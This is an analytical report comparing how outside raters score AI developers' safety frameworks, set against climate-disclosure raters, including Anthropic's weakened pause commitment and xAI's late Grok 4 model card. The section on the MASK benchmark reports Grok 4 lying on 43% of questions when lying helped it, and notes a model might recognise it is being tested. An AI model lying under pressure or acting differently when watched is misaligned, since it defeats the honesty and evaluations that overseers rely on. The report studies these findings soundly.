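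### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues explain the method in a paper that also gives scores for twelve companies. Those scores predate the update and are based partly on frameworks that companies have since replaced.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered six companies and considered everything each had published, including its research. TIME reported that the scale went up to 5 and that xAI got zero. Siméon Campos of SaferAI told TIME that the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments did such assessments themselves. By the July 2025 edition, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered, SaferAI had narrowed its review to frameworks, which it assessed against 65 criteria.

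Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for looking only at frameworks. Large companies publish more than small ones, so counting every document would favour them. Model cards vary in detail, even between models from the same developer. And a paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework commits the company to doing it in future. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list, in 2022. If its framework doesn't mention the practice, SaferAI can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Looking only at frameworks makes the rating more consistent, but a company gets no credit for work it reports elsewhere.

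The twelve companies are those that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and had done so. The criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and others developed, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and the steps by which a danger could lead to harm.
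- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it turns that limit into measurable thresholds.
- Risk treatment covers the protections themselves, such as security and limits on misuse, and whether the company keeps checking that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the public gets to see.

Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on defining its risk tolerance, for example, a company has to state the most risk it will accept in each area. It might measure this risk by economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario it considers unacceptable.

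A SaferAI researcher gives the company's framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 50% that it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. SaferAI uses smaller steps near the ends of the scale to separate a company that has written nothing from one that has written a sentence. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Where two approaches serve the same purpose, SaferAI can count the better one, so a company with weak internal testing could still get full marks if it commits to robust testing by outsiders.

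SaferAI gives its criteria unequal weights, some of which are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Risk identification is 25% of the total score, known risks are 40% of risk identification, and covering the risks described in the literature is half of known risks. This one criterion therefore makes up 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5%, of a company's final score. A criterion on the expertise of outside testers who look for unknown risks is worth only about 0.5%. A company that wanted to raise its score with little effort would start by improving the list of risks in its framework.

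One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies. The team read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. But they publish the passage and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with FLI's averaged letter grades.

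SaferAI has only read companies' descriptions of their measures, but some of its wording makes the scores sound like assessments of the implementation itself. Its definition of 100% describes implementation as "exemplary", and Semafor accordingly told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

### SaferAI's scores and the peer ceiling

The twelve companies scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%:

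| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
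| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues measure companies against an aspirational standard, drawn from industries that have managed serious risks for decades. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company is a third of the way to being safe. The paper says that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

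Some frameworks are also much stronger in some areas than others, which the overall scores don't show. xAI scored as well as Google DeepMind on identifying and analysing risks but got only 5% for treating them. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third mainly because of its governance score. Other weaknesses are common across the industry. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

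The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% for its audit rules and 0% for its risk officer, and another scores the reverse. With equal weights, each company averages 37.5%, but the peer ceiling is 75%. Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median score and 20 points above Anthropic's.

The 54% is a useful answer to a company that calls a high score impossible, because at least one competitor has already written each of the commitments behind it. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries but may have to wait for better methods of analysing AI risk.

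But the ceiling shows only what companies have been willing to write down. A developer could copy the best passages from its eleven competitors into its own framework and score 54% without changing anything its staff do. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap could make companies substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. The ceiling also depends on which companies SaferAI includes. Adding a thirteenth could not lower the ceiling, and could raise it if that company's framework had one excellent paragraph on a single subject.

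### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch around actions that a responsible developer should take, grouped into weighted categories. Stein-Perlman judged how fully each company had taken each action and combined the results into a percentage. The scores reflect actions such as doing safety research, as well as the content of a company's safety framework. Because one person chose the actions, set the weights and made the judgements, the scores are probably more consistent than a panel's would be, but no other rater's judgement could offset a mistake.

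AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues, whereas SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. SaferAI says the ratings differ because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling and monitoring risk than Google DeepMind's, and because AI Lab Watch also considered matters outside the frameworks.

An outsider who follows companies closely can catch things that a periodic index might miss. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch on xAI, whose draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds, so someone who read only that version would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

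The site depended on one person, and nobody has kept it current since Stein-Perlman moved on. The Future of Life Institute reports that the site was last updated on 15 September 2025 and its companion, AI Safety Claims, two weeks earlier. The main site's scores therefore leave out every model and framework released in the past year.

### The raters compared

The AI ratings aren't fully independent of one another. FLI took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence, but FLI's own reviewers did the grading. In its Existential Safety domain, FLI also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, adding newer papers and companies that the site never covered. So when FLI and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first, they are relying partly on the same evidence. They can still present it very differently. FLI's panel gave Anthropic's framework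 a B-, while SaferAI gave an earlier version 34%. The revision is unlikely to explain much of that difference, since a reviewer criticised it as a retreat.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both FLI's and SaferAI's results, because the two raters differ in how they treat companies that publish no safety framework. FLI gives Mistral, which has none, a failing grade. SaferAI leaves Mistral out of its table, while Cohere, which published a framework, comes last with 8%. A company that expects a low score from SaferAI could avoid it by publishing nothing, much as a company that fears a D from CDP can decline to answer. TPI prevents this by counting undisclosed information against the company.

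The AI raters also have no equivalent of TPI's gating or CDP's essential criteria, so a developer can do badly on something fundamental and make up for it elsewhere. In FLI's index, for example, Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing helps offset its D+ for Existential Safety.

| Rater | What it scores | Evidence | Scale | Who judges | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 37 indicators of safety practice in six domains | Public documents, benchmarks, news reports and a company survey | F to A+ | Seven outside experts, whose grades FLI averages | About twice a year |
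| SaferAI | Safety frameworks, on 65 weighted criteria | The framework only | 0 to 100% | Its own researchers, who publish their reasons | Irregularly; last updated July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Desirable actions in weighted categories | Mostly public information | 0 to 100% | One author | No updates since September 2025 |
| CDP | Questionnaire answers on climate, forests and water | The company's response, with outside checks on emissions for an A | D- to A | Software, trained outside partners and CDP's own team | Yearly |
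| TPI | Climate governance, and separately the company's emissions path | Public information, including some CDP responses | Levels 0 to 5 plus Five Star for governance; sector benchmarks for emissions | For governance, LSEG researchers record the answers and an algorithm sets the level | Governance scores weekly at LSEG; free website yearly |

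## Choosing what to measure so that promises are not scored as conduct

A rater can score what a developer promises, what it does, or what happens as a result. Most subjects can supply a criterion of each kind:

| Subject | Promise | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The company's framework commits it to test each new model | Before release, the company ran a trial comparing people who had the model with people who didn't | How much the released model helps someone who tries to misuse it |
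| Theft of model weights | The company commits to a security standard | Outside specialists tried to break in, and the company fixed what they found | Whether anyone has stolen the weights |
| Users in distress | The company commits to direct people at risk to help | The company tested this with clinicians and delayed a release to fix failures | How often such users come to harm |

Raters can find plenty of evidence on promises, some on conduct and very little on results. SaferAI deliberately scores only promises, while FLI mixes all three. Either choice is fine as long as readers know what the grade covers. A grade becomes misleading if the rater treats evidence of one as evidence of another, for example by giving a company credit for testing because it promised to test.

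Safety-washing takes different forms for promises, conduct and results. A company can improve its promises by editing a document. Conduct is harder to fake, but a company can do the work badly or describe only the parts that went well. Companies often choose how their results are measured, so although results look hardest to fake, a company can pick a measure on which its models would have improved anyway.

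### How promises lose their force

Discretionary wording is the simplest way to make a commitment that requires nothing. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". xAI could use none of them without breaking that commitment. A rater can check any commitment by asking what the company would have to do to break it. If no action would break it, the commitment deserves no credit, however detailed the text around it.

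A threshold can also be impossible to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. There is no agreed way to measure a year of AI progress, and Anthropic decides for itself when a model has reached the threshold. A measurable threshold is little better if crossing it has no consequences. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing the model.

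Other promises depend on competitors. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these positions apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop together on identical and verifiable terms. None of the three defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. The statements may be sincere, and lawmakers can learn something from them about what the companies would accept. But they don't commit any company to act, so a rater should count them as policy positions.

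Finally, a company can revise a promise. A rater who scores only the current framework will miss the change, because the old promise is no longer in it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's promise to pause is a good case to study because the company published both versions and explained the change at length.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety measures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, reads this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.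 The requirement did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the commitment but loosened some of the rules around it. Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate on their own into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter protections. It also lengthened one of its intervals between full assessments from three months to six. It listed both changes and the reasons for them in a changelog.

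Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. An appendix on competitors sets out when it will still delay:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
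- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about level, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong protections. The pressure to keep going would also be strongest then. The first two commitments require good evidence about competitors' plans and protections, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

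Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added three lessons from experience:

- Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models are already available.
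- Governments have moved slowly, and the political mood has shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to provide the strictest protections alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that called the highest of its security standards "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation led to the decision, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

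The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see developers' safety commitments as worthless. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat by Anthropic and its main competitors a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse it.

The argument about competitors is serious, and pausing alone might make things worse. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and it made the promise anyway, hoping that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the higher levels mattered. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that time came. Strictly speaking, it weakened the promise without breaking it, since by its own account it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which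 it would pause while less careful rivals continued.

Version 3.0 also added commitments that are easier to check. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If Anthropic cuts so much from the public report on a highly capable model that readers can't judge the report's conclusions, an outside reviewer must examine a fuller version and comment on it publicly. If a rater averaged everything in the new document, these gains might offset the loss of the pause commitment and leave the score almost unchanged.

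### A dated log of commitments

To stop such a change from vanishing into an average, a rater can keep a log in which each promise has its own entry and nobody deletes anything. For the pause commitment, it might look like this:

| Date | Version | Commitment | Depends on competitors? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Pause training if safety measures can't keep up | No | New |
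| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Don't train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | No | Kept in the policy, reworded |
| 31 March and 14 May 2025 | 2.1 and 2.2 | Pause if adequate protections aren't ready | No | Kept in the policy |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Delay in two situations, both defined by competitors' progress or protections | Yes | Weakened before the company had to act on it; reasons published |
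| 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026 | 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | No return to the earlier commitment, according to FLI's July index | Yes | Not restored |

The log records what Anthropic gave up and when, and leaves readers to judge whether its reasons justified the change. It also distinguishes Anthropic from a company that makes the same change silently, which should score worse. Anthropic makes the log easier to compile by listing past versions and publishing a marked-up comparison for most of them, though its list shows none for 3.0, the most heavily rewritten version.

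A rater needs some way to tell which revisions weaken a policy. One option is to check whether the new text allows anything the old text prohibited. Replacing a poor biology test with a better one allows nothing new. Continuing to train while protections aren't ready, because competitors are close behind, would have violated versions 1.0 to 2.2 but doesn't violate 3.0.

### Grok 4's missing model card

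The dispute over the pause is about a promise that nobody had yet tested. With Grok 4, the time to act had come. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for its cloud customers. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI still hadn't published a model card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

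At the Seoul summit, xAI agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. It had not joined the White House commitments of July 2023, in which other developers promised a report with every major release. Nolan cites no promise by xAI to publish a "model card" under that name. Raters who tried to judge whether xAI had broken a promise to publish a model card could therefore end up arguing about terms. A better criterion is whether the company published its test results by the day of release. On 9 July, xAI had not published them under any name.

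xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The results were worth knowing. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where human experts score 22%, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%. xAI wrote that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons because of these abilities, but didn't say when. For six weeks, outsiders could not tell from xAI's own reporting that the model was this capable, or whether protections were in place.

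A rater might record the August document as "published late" and give it partial credit. With full credit, a company that informs the public after six weeks would score the same as one that informs it on the first day.

xAI has since published more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. For a later model, Grok 4.5, xAI wrote that the card's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities. A criterion that asks only whether a model card exists would give the same yes to both, so the rater has to check which safety tests each one reports.

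### What happened to climate targets that ended in 2020

Most promises in safety frameworks have not yet been tested, but many climate targets have passed their deadlines. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined corporate targets that ended in 2020. The researchers used companies' own reports to CDP and kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. This left 1,041 companies, whose Scope 1 emissions made up about 5% of the world total.

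| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company kept answering CDP but stopped reporting on that target before its final year, without having met it. Finnair, Finland's national airline, is an example. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found that Finnair left its 2020 target out of its financial statements for that year. The airline had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

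Not all the companies in this group were hiding a failure. Jiang and colleagues think some were moving to more ambitious targets, and on average the group cut emissions about as much as the companies that succeeded. But among those with a target for total emissions, 63% would have missed it. The pandemic doesn't explain many of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

The failures drew little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of these admitted it. Only three companies' failures got press coverage, and all three had admitted them. The researchers also compared companies that failed with those that succeeded, before and after the results came out. They found no significant difference in share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or the environmental scores of two ESG rating providers, except that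 one provider, MSCI, gave lower scores to companies that missed unambitious targets. Announcing a target, however, had raised companies' scores from both providers.

Companies may also be more likely to drop a promise when they are under closer scrutiny. In countries that require environmental disclosure, 57% of companies achieved their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropping a target may harm a company less than missing it, though they also consider it possible that companies elsewhere report their successes less reliably. AI laws could create a similar incentive, because a developer that has to follow its published framework has a reason to remove any commitment it might not meet.

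### Whether a good process score predicts results

The study didn't test CDP's grades or TPI's levels, but its findings on targets are relevant to both, because both give credit for them. Companies with 2020 targets had better environmental performance than others that reported to CDP. That doesn't show that the targets helped, because companies already doing well may have been keener to set them. Companies that set targets in later years tended to perform worse. Jiang and colleagues think some of them may have seen that nobody was checking and announced targets they didn't intend to meet. If so, having a target became a weaker sign of good performance as more companies learned it was safe to announce one.

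Ambition didn't help predict which companies would fail. Interim progress was more informative, since companies whose targets disappeared were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. This gives AI raters a reason to prefer criteria with interim dates. A developer that promises strong security against theft by 2028 could say what it will have in place by the end of 2026, and a rater could check whether it does.

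TPI's own researchers cite mixed evidence on whether good management leads to lower emissions. A proper test would compare scores from one year with changes in emissions over the next several years, among companies of similar size in the same industry. An AI rater can't run an equivalent test yet, but it can archive every edition's scores and the reasons for them so that someone can later compare them with what companies did.

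Close reading of plans can also expose weaknesses that a checklist misses. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) examined 20 large food, technology, fashion and car companies in depth. None had a strategy of "reasonable" or "high" integrity, and only a few, including H&M Group, Stellantis and Apple, reached "moderate". The institute's review of all four editions, *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026), reports that none of the 55 companies assessed since 2022 has earned "high integrity" overall. The researchers spent days piecing together each company's strategy from annual reports, CDP answers and press releases. The institute's opinion piece *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that the present system "rewards ambition over action", and that an outside body has validated the targets of many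 companies with weak plans.

Even emissions figures can be hard to use. In 2024 the project estimated that the companies it assessed were on course for a median emissions cut of 30% from 2019 levels by 2030, while the Paris Agreement required a cut of almost half. A year later the team couldn't update this figure, largely because of confusing accounting and poor disclosure, according to *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) by Carbon Market Watch, which runs the project with NewClimate Institute. NewClimate now wants companies to add targets for specific changes to their business, such as the share of electric vehicles a carmaker sells. These are easier to check than a percentage cut in emissions that depends on how the company counts. AI raters could do the same, for instance by scoring the share of a developer's major releases for which outside testers finished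 their work before launch.

### Why AI has no Carbon Performance score

TPI can compare a company's emissions path with a benchmark because researchers can estimate how much the world can still emit and divide that amount up. To make a similar comparison, an AI rater would need three things that do not exist: an agreed limit on catastrophic risk, a rule for dividing it among developers, and a way to measure how much risk each one creates.

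The risk from one developer also depends on what the others have done. If a rival has already released a model that can help make a weapon, a second such model adds less danger. Anthropic calls this kind of argument a marginal risk analysis and allows itself to use one when deciding whether to go ahead. Marginal risk would be a perverse outcome score, because a company's score would improve whenever its competitors became more reckless. Anthropic also promises to report the absolute level of risk, but it judges that level itself, and no other developer has to use the same scale.

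Without a direct measure, raters could turn to incident records, commitments kept or safety benchmarks.

Incident records are useful because they document events that actually happened. In July 2025, days before Grok 4 came out, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler. Nolan reports that xAI apologised, and that when it found related problems in Grok 4, it changed the model's instructions and published the details. A rater can learn from this how the model failed and how the company reacted.

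Counting incidents is more difficult. Suppose one developer has 500 million users and 50 serious incidents, and another has 10 million users and five. The second has a tenth as many incidents but five times as many per user. If it also searches less thoroughly for problems, the true gap per user is even wider. As with missed climate targets, a plain count penalizes companies that disclose their failures. It is also often unclear whether the model caused the harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and courts may take years to decide. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute added a major-incidents indicator, which covers how companies handle harms their systems have caused or allegedly caused. Scoring the response is fairer than scoring the number of incidents, but it moves the criterion back towards conduct. Incident records also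 provide little evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened.

**Commitments kept** would be easier to count, given a log like the one above, but the result depends heavily on how the rater treats promises that disappear. In the climate study, 633 companies achieved their targets and 88 failed, a success rate of 88%. Including the 320 targets that disappeared lowers the rate to 61%. A company could also raise its rate by promising only what is easy, so a rater would have to weigh how demanding each promise was. Even then, the rate would measure only whether a company is reliable. A developer could keep every promise and still build something dangerous because it promised the wrong things. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in the outside review it commissions about once a year, which covers whether it followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

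**Safety benchmarks** appeal to raters because the scores can be compared across companies. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A test of truthfulness, for instance, may mostly reward knowing more facts. Ren and colleagues called passing off capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing".

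A rater can partly correct for this by comparing each model with others of similar ability. Suppose models with a general capability score of 70 typically get 75 on a safety test, while those with a capability score of 80 typically get 85. If a model with a capability score of 70 gets 85 on the safety test, it has done better than its ability predicts, which may reflect real safety work. The same result would be typical for a model with a capability score of 80.

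Researchers have since tried to build tests that separate the two from the start. Ren co-wrote one of these, MASK, a benchmark that defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own beliefs. Testers put the model in a situation where lying would help it, ask separately what it believes, and compare the answers. Simple errors don't count as lies, so greater knowledge shouldn't by itself improve the score. xAI reported that Grok 4 lied on 43% of MASK questions.

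MASK has critics as well. In the discussion under *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, one participant thought the model would suspect it was being tested. Another argued that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. xAI found that the model lied less when the standing instructions it gets before each conversation told it to be honest. That may be a useful protection, but a business customer who writes different instructions may not get it.

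A company's own benchmark results can also be more favorable than an outsider's. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in its main test, even when testers tried to trick it. Microsoft ran its own evaluations and found Grok 4 "less aligned" than other models it offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The two companies used different tests, so their reports may both be accurate, but a rater who had read only xAI's would have had little reason to worry.

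The Future of Life Institute uses four sets of benchmarks in its Current Harms domain, including two from Stanford. These benchmarks are reasonable evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but they can't measure catastrophic risk the way tonnes of carbon dioxide measure contributions to warming.

### The World Benchmarking Alliance's draft

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on sustainability, is redesigning its assessments around much the same distinction. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Draft Methodology for the Integrated Transition Assessment* (2026) proposes to score 2,000 companies from 2027 on three areas:

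- Planning covers commitments, targets, governance and roadmaps.
- Implementation covers the systems and money behind the plan, such as monitoring, procedures and investment.
- Performance covers measurable effects on people and the planet that an assessor can follow over time.

A three-by-three grid would show each company's separate scores in all three areas for climate, nature and social issues, so a reader could see at once if a company plans well but performs badly. The consultation ran from March to September 2026 and drew responses from more than 200 companies and other organisations, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Integrated Transition Assessment*.

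The draft is weaker where it adds the scores up. Each area earns from 0 points for no disclosure to 4 for "advanced". A total of 10 to 12 is an A, and 7 to 9 is a B. Three invented companies show what can happen:

| Company | Planning | Implementation | Performance | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent plans and systems, no results disclosed | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | B |
| Excellent plans and systems, middling results | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | A |
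| Middling plans and systems, excellent results | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | B |

The first company discloses no results but gets a B, the same grade as the third, which has the best possible results. The grid would show the difference, but many readers will look only at the letter grade.

AI raters can learn most from how the draft handles social issues, which, like AI safety, lack a common unit. The World Benchmarking Alliance concedes that social performance has no universally agreed, quantitative indicators, so it plans to choose some itself and define the progress it expects. Its examples include the share of workers who earn a living wage and the share of complaints that companies put right. Neither captures all of a company's effects on people, but both can be measured and are hard to improve by rewriting a policy.

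An AI rater could use the same three columns. A safety framework would count as planning, while tests a company has run, security it has installed and releases it has delayed would count as implementation. Performance could start with a few narrow measures, such as how often outside testers get past a released model's protections against requests for help with weapons, and how long the company takes to fix the flaws they find. For the risk of catastrophe itself, the accurate entry for every developer is "not measured", which would at least avoid counting a company's promises as performance.

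## Combining criteria into a grade, and why raters disagree

A rater that has scored dozens of criteria must combine the scores into a summary that readers can take in quickly. SaferAI calculates a weighted average, FLI relies on experts' discretion, and TPI and CDP use gating. Each method discards different information, and the methods can rank different companies first on the same evidence.

### What a single grade leaves out

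In a weighted average, a high score on one subject can make up for a low score on another, and someone who sees only the total can't tell. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's scores from July 2025, when Google DeepMind and xAI each got 31% for analysing and evaluating risk. On setting a risk tolerance, which made up 35% of that score, xAI got 57% and Google DeepMind got 3%. Google DeepMind must therefore have averaged about 46% on everything else, and xAI about 17%.

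Sometimes a high score on one criterion offsets a low score on a more important one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which covers the same round of scoring, Anthropic got 44% for decision-making and xAI got 40%. Anthropic scored 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, while xAI scored 10%. xAI nearly caught up by assigning its main risks to named owners, where it scored 75% and Anthropic 25%. SaferAI counts these two criteria equally, though many people would think that a rule for stopping a dangerous release matters more than a list of who is responsible for each main risk.

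Experts who choose their own emphasis can avoid that problem, but readers can't see what they emphasized. The choice of experts also matters. Axios points out that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel consists of prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Even if those concerns are justified, if all seven panelists gave a company a D, a reader couldn't tell how much of that agreement came from the evidence and how much from views they already shared.

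On a small panel, one reviewer can also change a published grade. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain, and one lowers OpenAI's grade by a full letter. The domain average falls by 0.2 and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.03. OpenAI's overall score fell by that amount between December 2025 and July 2026, enough to drop it below a C+. FLI added a new reviewer, Robert Trager, between those two editions. Nobody outside FLI can tell whether OpenAI's practices got slightly worse or the panel got slightly stricter.

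Gating avoids these hidden trade-offs, but it can give very different companies the same grade, as it did with Marlock and Tessen.

### Recalculating SaferAI's scores

SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. The table shows other ways to combine the dimension scores that Stelling and colleagues published for the five highest-scoring companies.

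| Company | Equal weights | Weakest dimension | Governance left out | At least 25% in every dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 29% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 20% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% | No |

Anthropic comes first when the four dimensions are weighted equally, because it scores 49% on governance to OpenAI's 35%. It is also three points ahead on treating risk, but six behind on identifying it and seven behind on analysing it. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. It is hard to see what evidence could show that 25% is a better weight than 19%.

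Ranking companies by their weakest dimension makes sense if the dimensions depend on each other. A developer with excellent protections may still fail to use them in time if it can't tell how dangerous its model is. Stelling and colleagues similarly say that companies without basic inputs, such as a defined risk tolerance, may be unable to show that they have set their thresholds and protections at the right level. An average is more suitable when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. SaferAI allows this for some individual criteria, but it is less plausible for whole dimensions, since a detailed list of risks doesn't compensate for having no protections. Under the weakest-dimension rule, xAI would fall to joint last of the twelve companies because it scored 5% for treating risk.

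Only OpenAI passes the rule that requires 25% in every dimension, but a small change in the threshold or the scores could change this result. At a threshold of 20%, Anthropic would also pass, and at 30% every developer would fail. Anthropic misses the 25% threshold by four points, in a dimension where the researchers often had to choose between scoring a criterion 25% or 50%. It could have passed if they had decided a few close calls differently.

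The top and bottom groups are more stable than the exact ranking. When governance is left out, the same five companies are still at the top and the same three (Magic, Naver and Cohere) are still at the bottom. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders, have much fuller frameworks than Cohere, but not that either is ahead of the other.

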